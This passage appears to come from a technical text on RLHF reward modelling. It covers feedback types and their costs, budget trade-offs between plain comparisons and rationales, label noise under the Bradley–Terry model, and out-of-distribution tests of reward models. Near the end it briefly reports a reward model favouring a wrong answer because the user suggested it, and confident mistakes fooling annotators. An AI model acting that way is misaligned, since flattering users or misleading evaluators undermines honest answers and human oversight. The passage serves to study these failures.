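Text submitted by human annotators may also be machine-written. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators increasingly have chatbots do their work, and that being paid per example encourages shortcuts. Annotators are probably more tempted to use a chatbot when they have to write a critique than when they only have to click on the better response.

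### What richer feedback costs

Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much a piece of feedback conveys and how efficiently people can give it. They class this as a fundamental problem of RLHF that better engineering would not remove.

| Feedback | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Easy to give | Don't show preference strength precisely |
| Scores | Show preference strength | Take more effort, and annotators use the scale inconsistently |
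| Labels from a fixed list | Can take little effort | The list may lack the right label |
| Corrections | Show a better answer | Take a lot of effort and depend on the annotator's skill |
| Comments in words | Convey a lot in one judgment | Are imprecise and hard to turn into a reward |

Sometimes no number of cheap comparisons can replace richer feedback. In an example from Casper and colleagues, annotators always value one type of answer at 1. They value another type at 10 in 40 percent of cases, but at 0 in the other 60 percent because they overlook its merits. Comparisons therefore favor the first type 60 to 40, even though the second has an average value of 4 and the first only 1. More comparisons would only confirm the wrong ranking, whereas scores would show that the second type has the higher average.

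In most cases, though, a developer could spend the same money on more plain choices, so a fair test compares methods on the same budget. The experiment in which annotators marked errors in a text comes close to this, since both kinds of feedback took about the same time per question. The model trained on the marked errors had a small lead in overall quality. Most experiments with rationales, critiques and edits instead compare methods on equal numbers of pairs or prompts. In one of them, adding rationales to DPO cut the number of pairs needed for a given win rate to about a third. This would save money only if a pair with a rationale cost less than about three times as much as a plain one. A model wrote those rationales, so the result doesn't show whether human ones would be worth their cost.

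According to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, researchers have done little work on which form of feedback suits a given budget. For example, suppose an annotator needs two and a half minutes to compare two long answers and another 30 seconds to write a one-sentence reason. In an hour, they could make 24 choices without reasons or 20 with them.

| One hour of work | Belief in correctness only |
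|---|---|
| 24 plain choices, correct answer always longer | 0.33 |
| 20 choices with unreliable rationales (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.54 |
| 24 plain choices, correct answer shorter in three of them | 0.84 |
| 20 choices with reliable rationales (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) | more than 0.99 |

The figures for rationales assume typical results, and the third row assumes the annotator picks the correct answer in all three unusual pairs. Under these assumptions, a few well-designed pairs are more useful than an hour of unreliable explanations. However, the developer has to know to vary length, and finding or writing such pairs also costs money. Rationales can reveal a feature that nobody had thought of, so even a few rationales may be worth buying early in a project.

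AI feedback also involves a trade-off between cost and quality. In the test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $15 per million tokens and GPT-5 mini cost $2, but with human critiques to compare against, Gemini classified only three more critiques correctly. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 mini.

### Why accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. In the example, the correct answer is also the longer one in those pairs, so the correctness-only and length-only weightings rank every pair the same way and have identical accuracy. If the correct answer is shorter in 5 percent of the test pairs, the correctness-only weighting agrees with 88 percent of the annotators' choices and the length-only weighting with 84 percent, a difference a developer could easily overlook. On the pairs where the correct answer is shorter, the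 figures are 88 and 12 percent, so accuracy on those pairs is worth reporting separately.

Accuracy can also hide errors in the labels. If a share s of the labels is swapped at random, and P is the original probability that the annotator chooses the better answer, the probability that the dataset records it as chosen is

(1 − s) × P + s × (1 − P)

With P at 0.88, the Bradley–Terry model fits the following differences in score.

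| Share of labels swapped | Probability that the better answer is recorded as chosen | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The better answer keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong, so with enough data, accuracy on clean test pairs need not fall before then. But the difference between the two answers' scores has already halved when about 20 percent of the labels are wrong.

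Wu found a similar pattern after swapping labels in HH-RLHF. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved the average score difference for a reward model with 86 million parameters, and it took 33 percent to halve it for a model with two billion. Swapping 10 percent changed the smaller model's ranking of 11 percent of the test pairs but lowered its accuracy by only 0.9 points, because about 6 percent of the pairs went from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right.

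Swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score differences did far more damage than swapping them on the 30 percent with the largest. Careless or invented judgments are probably most common on near-ties, so random errors are a poor model of them.

Developers need tests that separate features that usually occur together to find out whether a reward model has learned the right one. These tests can use rewritten answers, pairs in which style and quality conflict, or answers played as speech. Recent reward models still have trouble with such tests. Many did little better than guessing in the hardest setting of RM-Bench (2025), and in 2026 even the leader on RewardBench 2 sometimes favored a wrong answer because the user had suggested it.

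Testing a reward model outside its training distribution can reverse a developer's judgment of the data. After Movva and colleagues flipped the LMArena votes against refusals, their reward model did much better on the safety questions of RewardBench 2. It would probably score worse on new LMArena votes of the same kind, because it would disagree with the voters.

Developers can also use the reward model to train a language model and have people judge the new answers. Casper and colleagues warn that this is expensive and noisy, and that it measures human approval, which the reward model was trained to predict. If confident mistakes fooled the annotators during training, they may fool the evaluators too. Testing on questions with known answers avoids this problem but can't cover matters of taste.
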